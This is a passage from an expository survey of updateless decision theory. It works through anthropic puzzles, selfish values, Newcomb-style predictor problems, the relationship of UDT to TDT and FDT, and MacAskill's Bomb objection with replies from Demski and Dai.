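| The copies' average welfare | 1/2 − x | $0.50 | SSA |
| Herself, and on heads whichever copy exists | 1/2 − x | $0.50 | SSA |
| Only her own body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | $0.67 | SIA |

The last two rows show two kinds of selfishness. If Beauty identifies with anyone who has her psychology, she minds losing x on heads even if Snow White is the one who exists. If she cares only about her own body, she does not mind that loss, so on heads she loses x only half the time, and the policy is worth ¼ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x).

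An agent who cares about average welfare may also count people outside the experiment in the average. If there are n of them, the highest price the agent will pay is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This rises from 50 cents with no others to about 65 cents with ten, and approaches 67 cents as n grows. Armstrong compares this to a familiar difficulty with SSA, whose probabilities depend on who belongs to the "reference class" of observers from which the agent is supposedly drawn. In his version, the agent chooses whom to care about instead of choosing a reference class.

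Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision if she will remember the commitment and still have the same preferences. The second, which covers the version without a Sunday, is that the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. For the selfish cases he adds a third, that agents should choose alike in any two problems with the same possible joint choices and the same utilities. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object that the third principle builds in the reasoning of EDT. He replies that selfish agents would benefit if everyone followed the principle, but a causal decision theorist could accept that and still ask why she should follow it herself.

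### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument

Nick Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In it, physicists have two equally good theories. One implies a universe with a trillion observers, and the other implies one with a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother. He reasons that he is a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe, so he will bet on it at those odds, even against strong experimental evidence.

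Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. If the philosopher wants to maximize everyone's total welfare, he should accept the extreme odds. A bet that wins him a dollar in the larger universe also wins a dollar for each of his counterparts, so even an enormous loss in the smaller universe is worth risking. If he is selfish, he doesn't value the others' winnings and should bet at even odds. On this account, the bet seems absurd because readers imagine a selfish philosopher.

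If the philosopher is selfish, his decision depends on the kind of selfishness. A philosopher who cares only about his own body would give little weight to losing in the smaller universe, because he would almost certainly not exist there. He should therefore accept the extreme odds too, by the same calculation as for Beauty and Snow White.

In the Doomsday argument, SSA makes an early end to humanity more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests, because someone born as early as we were is a more typical member of a small human race than of a large one. Armstrong looks for a decision that would show the same bias. Suppose event X, which has probability p, would let humanity survive and reach a total of L people over its history, and that otherwise the total will be a smaller number, S. Event Y also has probability p but has nothing to do with survival. An agent who cares about average welfare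 chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if X happens and one that pays $1 if Y happens. Spread over everyone, they are worth

Ticket on X: p/L
Ticket on Y: p · [p/L + (1 − p)/S]

If p is 1/2, L is a trillion and S is 100 billion, the ticket on Y is worth 5.5 times as much to her, although the events are equally likely. She prefers it because a dollar raises average welfare more when there are fewer people, though her choice looks like a fear of extinction. An agent who cares about total welfare would be indifferent between the tickets. Armstrong concludes that the argument gives no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant.

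### Probability as caring

Armstrong replaced probabilities of location but kept ordinary probabilities for coins and physical theories. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, had already considered replacing those too. He listed four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all the worlds are real, and the weights express beliefs about which one the agent is in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is. Or perhaps all are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

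Dai thought all four readings had the same problem. An agent's weights before any observation should express complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, giving more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate requires choosing a programming language. Saying that evolution supplied the weights doesn't solve the problem, because evolution would have needed a starting point too. Dai leaned toward the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

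An agent's weights on possible worlds can be read as how much it cares about each one, because they enter the calculation only when multiplied by utilities. An agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two worlds makes the same choices as one who weights them equally but whose utilities in the first are nine times as large. Nobody could tell from their choices whether they differ in belief or in concern, so the argument doesn't favour reading the weights as concern over reading them as belief.

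A critic in the comments thought that Dai had made the difference between a creationist and an atheist a matter of taste. The critic asked why, if there is no fact about which world is real, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that choosing the initial weights would belong to moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function, but that what follows from the weights would not be arbitrary. He also asked whether someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would start spending all her money on lottery tickets. If not, she already cares more about worlds that follow simple rules.

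The critic called this a good point but had another explanation for avoiding such bets. He had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it hadn't worked. He took his memories as evidence that his experience would continue in an orderly world. An agent who follows UDT could also act differently after such memories, but whether she should expect order to continue depends on the weights she started with.

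The objection that this only moves the question from belief to preference is easier to answer for locations than for worlds. Suppose Beauty isn't betting and only wants her probability of heads, q, to be accurate. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. If she adds up the penalties from every waking, she expects ½(1 − q)² + ½ · 2q², which is smallest at q = 1/3. If she averages them within each experiment, she expects ½(1 − q)² + ½q², which is smallest at q = 1/2. So even if she cares only about accuracy, she has to decide how much each waking counts. That choice makes no difference for an ordinary coin toss with one observer either way, because both methods give 1/2. The argument therefore supports Armstrong's limited replacement better than Dai's general one.

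Many philosophers still treat Beauty's question as one about evidence. Ackermans argued in June 2026 that if Beauty dreams, she can give heads a probability of 1/2 while dreaming and then learn something when the researchers wake her that lowers that probability. With two further assumptions about her dreams, it falls to 1/3. Someone who reads probability as caring could accept this argument and still ask how much weight Beauty should give to each waking when she acts.

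Dai has not claimed that the problem is solved. In 2009 he acknowledged that his proposal might just add another hard problem to those grouped under "values", and that it might never be solved there. In 2023 he wrote that treating rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences seemed to sidestep the issue, and asked where such preferences were supposed to come from.

### Selfish values

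The question is especially awkward for selfish preferences. Suppose an egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. She doesn't know which of them she will be. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, she expects half a unit if the chooser is selfish and one unit if it is generous, so she wants the chooser to be generous. But the chooser, if it is still an egoist, will take the 1 unit for itself. She would therefore want to change her own values before she is copied.

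This example comes from the discussion of Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility could depend only on its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works this way.
- It could have a fixed utility function over whole worlds, with a detailed description of itself written in from the start.
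- It could begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

Dai argued that agents of the first and third kinds would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so they are not reflectively consistent, meaning that they would choose to replace their own way of deciding. The second kind avoids this problem but needs a detailed description of itself, which people are not born with.

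Only the second design fits UDT. UDT's utility function U applies to complete histories of the world, in which nothing marks one person as "me". U can give more weight to the copy in room 1 than to the copy in room 2, but the same weighting then applies to both copies' choices, so U cannot make each copy favour itself. The form of the function therefore excludes indexical values, which depend on who or where the agent is.

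One commenter replied that a brain doesn't need a description of its owner, because it can point to whoever it is in. He compared this to a file's position in a computer's memory, which still leads to the right data if someone moves the computer. The comparison explains how people could be selfish without an inborn description of themselves, but not how selfishness could survive copying. After copying there are two computers, and the same position leads to different data in each.

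Another commenter wondered whether people really have selfish values or just unconsciously assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to do so.

A defender of UDT might also compare the egoist with a person who never saves for retirement. In both cases, earlier and later selves want different things, and both people might do better if they settled on one set of values. But the person who doesn't save is usually worse off later herself, while the copy that takes 1 unit of pleasure loses nothing. Once that copy exists, it has no selfish reason to honour a bargain that would have been good for its predecessor.

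Dai saw more than one way to resolve the conflict and did not know which to recommend. An AI that loses concern for others as it observes more would freeze its current values, since that is the best way to promote them. A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let her observations narrow her concern, and try to restore her earlier values. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Or she might keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she values not being too alien.

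In 2023 Wei Dai put indexical values first in a list of unsolved problems in decision theory. He wrote that UDT "solves" this problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, though people seem to have them. He also didn't think people should simply go back to CDT, because anyone who did and could modify herself would have a reason to give up both CDT and her indexical values.

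## Newcomb's problem and other cases with predictors

A predictor who simulates an agent has in effect copied her, so UDT handles predictors much as it handles copies. The agent considers the logical consequences of her choice, which may include a forecast someone made years ago, and does not condition on what she has observed.

Sometimes only one of these features matters. The last column of the table gives whatever makes her choose differently from a causal decision theorist.

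| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one | Take one | Logical consequences |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Logical consequences |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Logical consequences and not conditioning |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Logical consequences and not conditioning |
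| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, unless she has already noticed her urge | Smoke if the lesion acts through an urge she notices; otherwise unclear | None if she smokes |

### Newcomb's problem

In the original problem, the agent can make only one observation, so her policy is just an act. The world program forecasts what S will return, fills the opaque box if the forecast is "one box", and then calls S to determine the agent's actual choice. Suppose M gives the forecast a 95% chance of matching S's output, whichever output that is. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, the same as under EDT.

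The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes a full box from an empty one, so conditioning on her observations makes no difference. Her decision depends on whether she treats the forecast as linked to her choice. If she used her prior but held the forecast fixed, she would take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

How the predictor works can matter. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. Under CDT, she would then have no reason to commit to one box even years in advance, because any commitment after her birth comes too late to affect the forecast. Under UDT, she should take one box if the predictor uses her genes to work out what her decision algorithm will return. If the predictor has only noticed that people with a certain gene tend to take one box, it is less clear that the forecast depends on her algorithm. The smoking lesion raises the same difficulty.

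### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who cannot communicate. In each cell, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is her copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under CDT, the agent assigns a fixed probability p to her copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p to her and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets 1.

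Under UDT, she notices that the world program calls S twice with the same input, so either both players get 2 or both get 1, and she cooperates. She would also cooperate under EDT if she were confident that the copy would match her. If the other player makes the same choice as her with probability m, whatever she does, her expected payoff is 2m from cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) from defecting, so she should cooperate when m is above 75%.

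*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique of a theory similar to UDT, favors getting cooperation another way, by giving the agents different values. If each adds the other's payoff to her own, cooperating is worth 4 when the other cooperates and 3 when the other defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where nobody else's welfare is at stake, but the critic thinks such problems practically never arise.

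UDT also requires a decision about whose payoff counts, since its utility function covers the whole history of the world. When the copies receive identical inputs, this makes no difference, because cooperation is better for both. If each copy sees her room number and the utility function counts only the room 1 copy's payoff, then under UDT1.1 the copy in room 1 should defect and the one in room 2 should cooperate, which gives the first copy 3 and the second nothing. If the function counts both payoffs equally, both should cooperate.

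### Transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. They credit it to Gary Drescher. The predictor adds the million only if it forecasts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She might see a full box or an empty one, so without randomizing she has four policies. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

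| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

Under UDT, she therefore leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million and takes it when she doesn't. Under CDT and EDT, she takes both boxes in either case. EDT recommends this even when she sees the million because taking one box is then no longer evidence that the million is there.

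She needs both features of UDT to leave the $1,000. If she considered the logical consequences of her choice but conditioned on seeing the million, she would ignore the cases in which the box is empty and take the extra $1,000. If she kept her prior but treated the forecast as fixed, she would expect to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, however likely the million was.

It also matters exactly what the predictor forecasts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor simply forecasts whether the participant will take one box or both. An agent with the first policy in the table would make either forecast come true, because she takes one box if the predictor expected that and filled it, and both if the predictor expected that and left it empty. The description therefore no longer determines how likely she is to find the million. Always taking one box avoids this uncertainty and is worth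 about $990,000, so under UDT she might have to take only an empty box and leave the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider their version equivalent to a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. Her expected cost is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 with a policy of paying and $990,000 with a policy of not paying. Under UDT she pays, while under CDT and EDT she has no reason to pay once she reaches the city. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and suspect that these philosophers are reacting to how the stories are told.

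### Counterfactual mugging

The agent who gives up $1,000 in the transparent game or in the desert has usually gained from being predictable, but the agent who pays in the counterfactual mugging has not. In the version in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), Omega, which is honest and can predict the agent's answer, tells her that a fair coin has landed tails and asks her for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay on tails.

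Nesov ruled out several easy reasons for paying. Omega will never return, and the agent had no warning, so she couldn't arrange beforehand for someone to fine her $1,000 if she refused. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of the quantum multiverse, so she can't reason that other versions of her are collecting the prize. Paying brings her no benefit in her own world. However, a policy of paying has an expected value before the toss of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

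The program for the problem in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* swaps the two sides of the coin and starts the agent with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it calls a prediction routine rather than S itself. The routine predicts what S would return on "heads", and the program adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

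With a perfect predictor, the agent's final balance is:

| Policy | Heads (Omega asks) | Tails (Omega may reward her) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The prediction routine depends on S's answer to "heads", so the algorithm gives both possible balances their prior weight of 1/2 and returns "give $100".

The predictor can be far from perfect. Suppose it is right with probability p, whether she would pay or refuse. The two policies are then worth:

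Pay: ½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p
Refuse: ½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000(1 − p)) = 5,100 − 5,000p

Paying is better when 10,000p > 5,050, or p > 0.505. The break-even accuracy of 50.5% follows the same formula as in Newcomb's problem, (1 + r)/2, where r is now $100 divided by $10,000. The coin doesn't affect the threshold because it halves both the chance of paying and the chance of winning.

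If the predictor is more accurate for one kind of agent than for the other, whether paying is better depends only on how much more likely the predictor is to forecast payment if she would pay than if she wouldn't. Paying is better if the difference is more than one percentage point. Dai's calculation did not specify this margin.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* compares what an agent would agree to at different times. Suppose Omega predicts her choice by scanning her and later simulating her. If she is offered a way to bind herself, the result depends on when she receives the offer.

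| When she can commit herself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After Omega asks for the $100 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Before the scan, her commitment causes the simulation to pay. A commitment made after the scan can't do this, so a causal decision theorist refuses, even though she doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An evidential decision theorist still agrees if she takes her choice as evidence of what the simulation does. Once she learns that the coin has gone against her, she no longer gives the prize any weight, and she refuses too. The second row therefore shows the effect of considering more than causal consequences, and the third shows the effect of not conditioning on how the coin landed.

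LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* distinguishes cases in which an updateless policy helps the agent in her current situation from cases in which it helps other possible versions of her. Parfit's hitchhiker is in the first group, since a traveller who wouldn't pay would probably still be in the desert. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays the $100 gets nothing back, and whether it can be rational for her to pay is the most disputed question about UDT.

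Her prior also has to make this game likely enough compared with its opposite. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose she will meet one of the two, with probability p that it is No-mega. With Nesov's amounts, paying Omega gains (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing gains p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. Others replied that she knows Omega exists once it appears, and has no comparable evidence of No-mega. UDT can't easily use that reply, because it is supposed to choose the policy that is best by the prior, before Omega appears. A defender can say instead that the prior already gives more weight to Omega appearing alone than to Omega appearing while No-mega watches.

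### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, tobacco is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

Under CDT, the agent smokes. If q is her probability of having the lesion, her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.99 − 0.98q whether or not she smokes, and smoking adds $1,000. Under EDT, she refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 10.8% if she smokes and 89.2% if she doesn't, so she values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000.

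Defenders of EDT often answer with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by giving people an urge to smoke, the agent can notice the urge before she decides. The urge is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well enjoy it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT with this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

An agent who follows UDT reaches the same answer about smoking when she can feel the urge. The urge is part of the input to S, and a policy gives one act for people who feel it and one for people who don't. In the world program, the lesion causes both the urge and the cancer, and nothing that S returns affects either. The value of a policy is

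1,000,000 · P(no cancer) + 1,000 · P(she smokes)

and the first term is the same for every policy. She therefore smokes whether or not she feels the urge, and not conditioning on it changes nothing. Unlike the tickle defence, this reasoning leaves her choice in Newcomb's problem alone. However well she knows her own inclinations, the forecast still depends on what S returns.

It is harder to say what she should do if the lesion produces no feeling and instead changes how she decides. People with the lesion might run an algorithm that tends to return "smoke". Her algorithm's output is then evidence about which algorithm she has, and no earlier observation has given her that evidence. If M varies only the output and whatever computes it, whether she has the lesion stays fixed, so she should smoke. If M instead estimates how common the lesion is among agents whose algorithm returns "smoke",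 smoking is again evidence of the lesion, and she may have to refrain. Dai's formula allows either version of M. Dai also gave S access to its own source code, so she might be able to check for the lesion's effects before deciding. Her situation would then resemble the one in which she observes the urge.

A small change to the story makes refraining clearly right under UDT. Suppose a surgeon predicts what each newborn's algorithm will return and implants the lesion only if the answer is "smoke". If the surgeon is never wrong, a policy of refraining is worth $990,000 and a policy of smoking $11,000. The lesion now corresponds to the empty box in Newcomb's problem. The statistics could be the same as before, but the lesion now depends on the algorithm's output instead of causing it.

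Yudkowsky proposed a test to separate cases like Newcomb's problem from cases like the smoking lesion. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself early enough would commit to taking one box, since this would change the forecast, but not to giving up smoking, since this wouldn't remove the lesion. The test works for the usual versions of these cases, but its result is doubtful when a predictor derives her choice from her genes. The forecast still depends on what her algorithm returns, but a commitment made after her birth would come too late to change it, just as it would come too late to remove the lesion.

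### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and the later functional decision theory (FDT) also lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a copy. According to LessWrong, Dai's theory began as something like a guess at TDT, because Yudkowsky had been slow to publish it. The theories differ in what the agent conditions on and in how she works out the effects of her choice.

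| Theory | Does she condition on what she has seen? | How she represents a choice |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | As a change to her act and whatever the act causes |
| EDT | Yes | As the fact that she performs the act |
| TDT | Yes | As a change to the result of her computation in a causal diagram |
| FDT | No | As a change to the output of her decision function and whatever depends on it |
| UDT | No | As an output or policy of her algorithm, with M estimating what would follow |

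Under TDT, the agent draws a causal diagram of her situation and includes a node for the result of the computation she is carrying out. Her act and the prediction both depend on that node, so changing it changes both. But she also conditions on what she has observed, which seems to give her a reason to refuse to pay in a one-off counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, an older wiki page, lists TDT's answer as undefined but adds that Yudkowsky favoured paying if Omega would keep coming back.

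FDT is closer to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares define it using subjunctive dependence, a relation that holds between two systems when they compute the same function, as two working calculators do. A coincidental similarity, such as both calculators being pink, does not count. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision function gave a different output, and changes only what depends on that function. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because a good forecast of her choice depends on her decision function, and she smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not.

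When an FDT agent sees a million in a transparent box, she treats what she sees as the input to her decision function, but still considers that the box would probably have been empty if the function returned "take both" on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her as comparing acts, but say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which she compares policies, as in UDT1.1. The choice of version doesn't affect the cases in their paper. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) call FDT a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT.

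The remaining disagreement between UDT and FDT is about how to suppose that an algorithm returned something it doesn't return. Soares, whom LessWrong quotes on this point, wrote that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal diagrams here. Dai hoped that ordinary conditioning by an agent who is uncertain about logic would be enough. The two theories could therefore differ about a lesion that changes the way people decide. When the agent imagines a different output, FDT's method holds the lesion fixed, while conditioning might change her probability of having it. Neither theory has a complete method, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

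### A causal reasoner who may be a simulation

CDT needs no such method, and Cooper and colleagues examine whether it can lead to the same choices if the agent changes her beliefs about where she is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates her, and she gives equal probability to being the simulation and being the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

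½ · 1,000,000 − ½ · 1,000 = $499,500

She would need only about a 0.1% probability of being simulated to prefer taking one box. If she is the simulation, she must also care about how much the real agent wins. A simulation that cared only about its own existence would have no reason to give up the second box.

The calculation can match the value of a policy exactly. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation when the predictor is 75% accurate because it simulates her only half the time. She therefore values one-boxing over two-boxing by (1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $1,000, or about $332,667. The one-boxing policy is worth $750,000 and the two-boxing policy is worth $251,000. The difference of $499,000 equals her figure multiplied by 1.5, the average number of decisions she makes per game.

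The same approach works for transparent boxes if the predictor always simulates an agent who sees the million. Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes. The real box would then be empty, so if she sees the million she must be in the simulation, where taking one box would cause the predictor to fill the real box. Her plan to take both is therefore unstable. In the counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega simulates the request only when the coin lands heads. Whoever hears the request is then equally likely to be the real agent on tails or the simulation on heads, so the expected value of paying is ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. According to LessWrong's page on UDT, agents who follow CDT or EDT can also reach UDT's answer if they allow that they may be in Omega's simulation.

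Many predictors don't run simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still give some probability to being the entity in the predictor's mind, on the grounds that it behaves as she does. They then ask how much weight she should give to each thing that depends on her policy. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Let p be the probability that Dorothea cooperates. She thinks that each time Theodora wakes, the probability that Theodora cooperates is

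1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and assign probability 6/7 to being simulated.

With these beliefs, three plans are stable under CDT:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
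|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

They include both the best policy and the worst possible one, at 0.36. If Dorothea expects to follow the worst policy, CDT gives her no reason to switch. Under UDT, she would compare the policies and choose 0.88.

Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever the behaviour of everyone who responds to the agent's choice varies smoothly with the probabilities she gives to her possible actions. The best policy is then always stable under CDT. But those beliefs can be strange. If two twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, the one in blue shoes may have to give some probability to being the one in red shoes. If she rules that out because she can see her own shoes, CDT may again lead her to defect.

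The method can fail when someone else's behaviour jumps suddenly. It also fails in some games if the agent and her simulation can't randomize independently. In one such game, she can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither for free. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation leaves behind. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random.

If the agent and her simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random wins $3 half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents after the $1 price. If their choices always match, any box she takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. A causal decision theorist can't settle on that policy. If she expects to take neither, she thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3, so taking one seems to be worth 50 cents. Taking a box still seems profitable if she changes her beliefs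 about where she is, as long as she gives some probability to being the real agent. Under UDT, she compares losing $1 with gaining nothing, so she takes neither box.

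## Whether it is rational to follow a policy against what one knows

The agent who pays in the counterfactual mugging knows that the coin has landed against her and that she will get nothing for her $100. The central objection to UDT is that someone who knows this has no reason to pay. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. The agent knows which situation she is in.
2. In that situation, one act is certain to turn out better for her than any other.
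3. If an agent knows that one act will turn out best, rationality requires her to perform it.
4. Therefore, rationality requires her to perform that act.

An agent who follows UDT can accept the first two premises. She knows how the coin landed and that she would be $100 richer if she refused. But she denies the third. In her view, an act is right if it belongs to the policy that is best by her prior, and that policy may include acts that leave her worse off in some situations.

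In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the third premise Guaranteed Payoffs and says that any plausible decision theory should respect it. He argues that an agent who faces no uncertainty doesn't need to calculate expected utilities and should just take the best outcome. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything by saying that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve as well.

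### The Bomb case

In MacAskill's counterexample, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and the agent will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated her, intending to put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right and to leave Left empty if it chose Left. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right, and her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted, so sticking to a policy now can't benefit her later.

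Under CDT and EDT, she pays the $100 and lives. Under FDT, the theory that MacAskill was criticizing, she takes Left.

An updateless agent compares policies for what to do on seeing the bomb. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb too, and that the agent takes Left whenever Left is empty. Let D be the sum of money whose loss she would consider as bad as burning to death.

| On seeing the bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected cost |
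|---|---|---|---|
| She takes Left | Left is empty, so she pays nothing | She burns to death | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| She takes Right | Left has a bomb, so she pays $100 | Left is empty, so she pays nothing | About $100 |

Even if D is a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of only a trillionth of a dollar. Taking Right becomes the better policy if D is above about $10²⁶ or if the predictor is inaccurate enough. If D is $10 million, Left is better only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

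A critic can accept these figures but object that they describe what the agent could have expected before the prediction, whereas she is now standing in front of a bomb and can save her life for $100. MacAskill considers the advice to take Left much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, answered in the comments on MacAskill's post. By the problem's description, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepted a bet at such odds and lost. The gambler was unlucky, but the bet was good. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should include a way to put agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do across everything that might then happen. If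 the problem were a choice between burning and paying $100, with no predictor, he would treat it as a different problem.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who could leave without paying her losses, in a casino that almost never offers good odds to people who would do that. But asking whether that gambler has a reason to pay raises the same question as Bomb, so the revised comparison doesn't settle it.

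MacAskill also argued that judging choices by the prior gives absurd results in everyday life. Suppose a woman expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and preferred hummus. He claimed that, by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski replied that an updateless agent would choose hummus, because she compares policies. If she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and eating the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, "always eat avocado" is worth 0.7 and "eat whichever I turn out to like" is worth 1. She uses the prior only to decide how to act on what she learns. This gives the same result as updating in the sandwich case but not in Bomb, where what she would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

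### Whether Bomb counts against UDT

The case applies to UDT at least as directly as to FDT, since UDT1.1 compares policies by definition. Demski thought UDT illustrated the dispute better because "gets the most utility" has a definite meaning in UDT, which is having the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior.

Some of MacAskill's other objections are about how to tell which events depend on the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. It may be computing a different function, or its makers may use the minus sign to mean "positive". He thinks there is no fact about which algorithm it runs apart from how someone interprets it. For UDT, this is a problem for M, the component that estimates what would follow from an output.

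Dai agreed that one version of the Bomb argument works, at least against UDT as a theory for human beings. He noted that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, the agent's response to a bomb has no effect on the prediction, so under UDT she takes Right. If it sees a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish person would reason that if she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her, and that if she is real, she should avoid the bomb. UDT can't represent this reasoning because it doesn't allow indexical values. Dai thought this didn't matter for AI systems, because nobody needs to build them with such selfish values.

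Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she had not bound herself and that taking Right was rational given her values. He did not know how to reply unless someone could show that such values are mistaken.

### When it pays to be irrational

MacAskill's case is extreme, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar objection in 2018 using an ordinary crime. *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with the standard view that some situations reward irrational people. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal an agent's secret. If she refuses to pay, both the secret and the blackmail come out, which hurts them both. Paying is better for her, and the blackmailer makes the threat because he knows this. He would have left her alone if he had known that she would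 refuse out of spite. Schwarz accepts that she would be better off as a spiteful person, but not that this makes it rational to refuse once she has received the threat.

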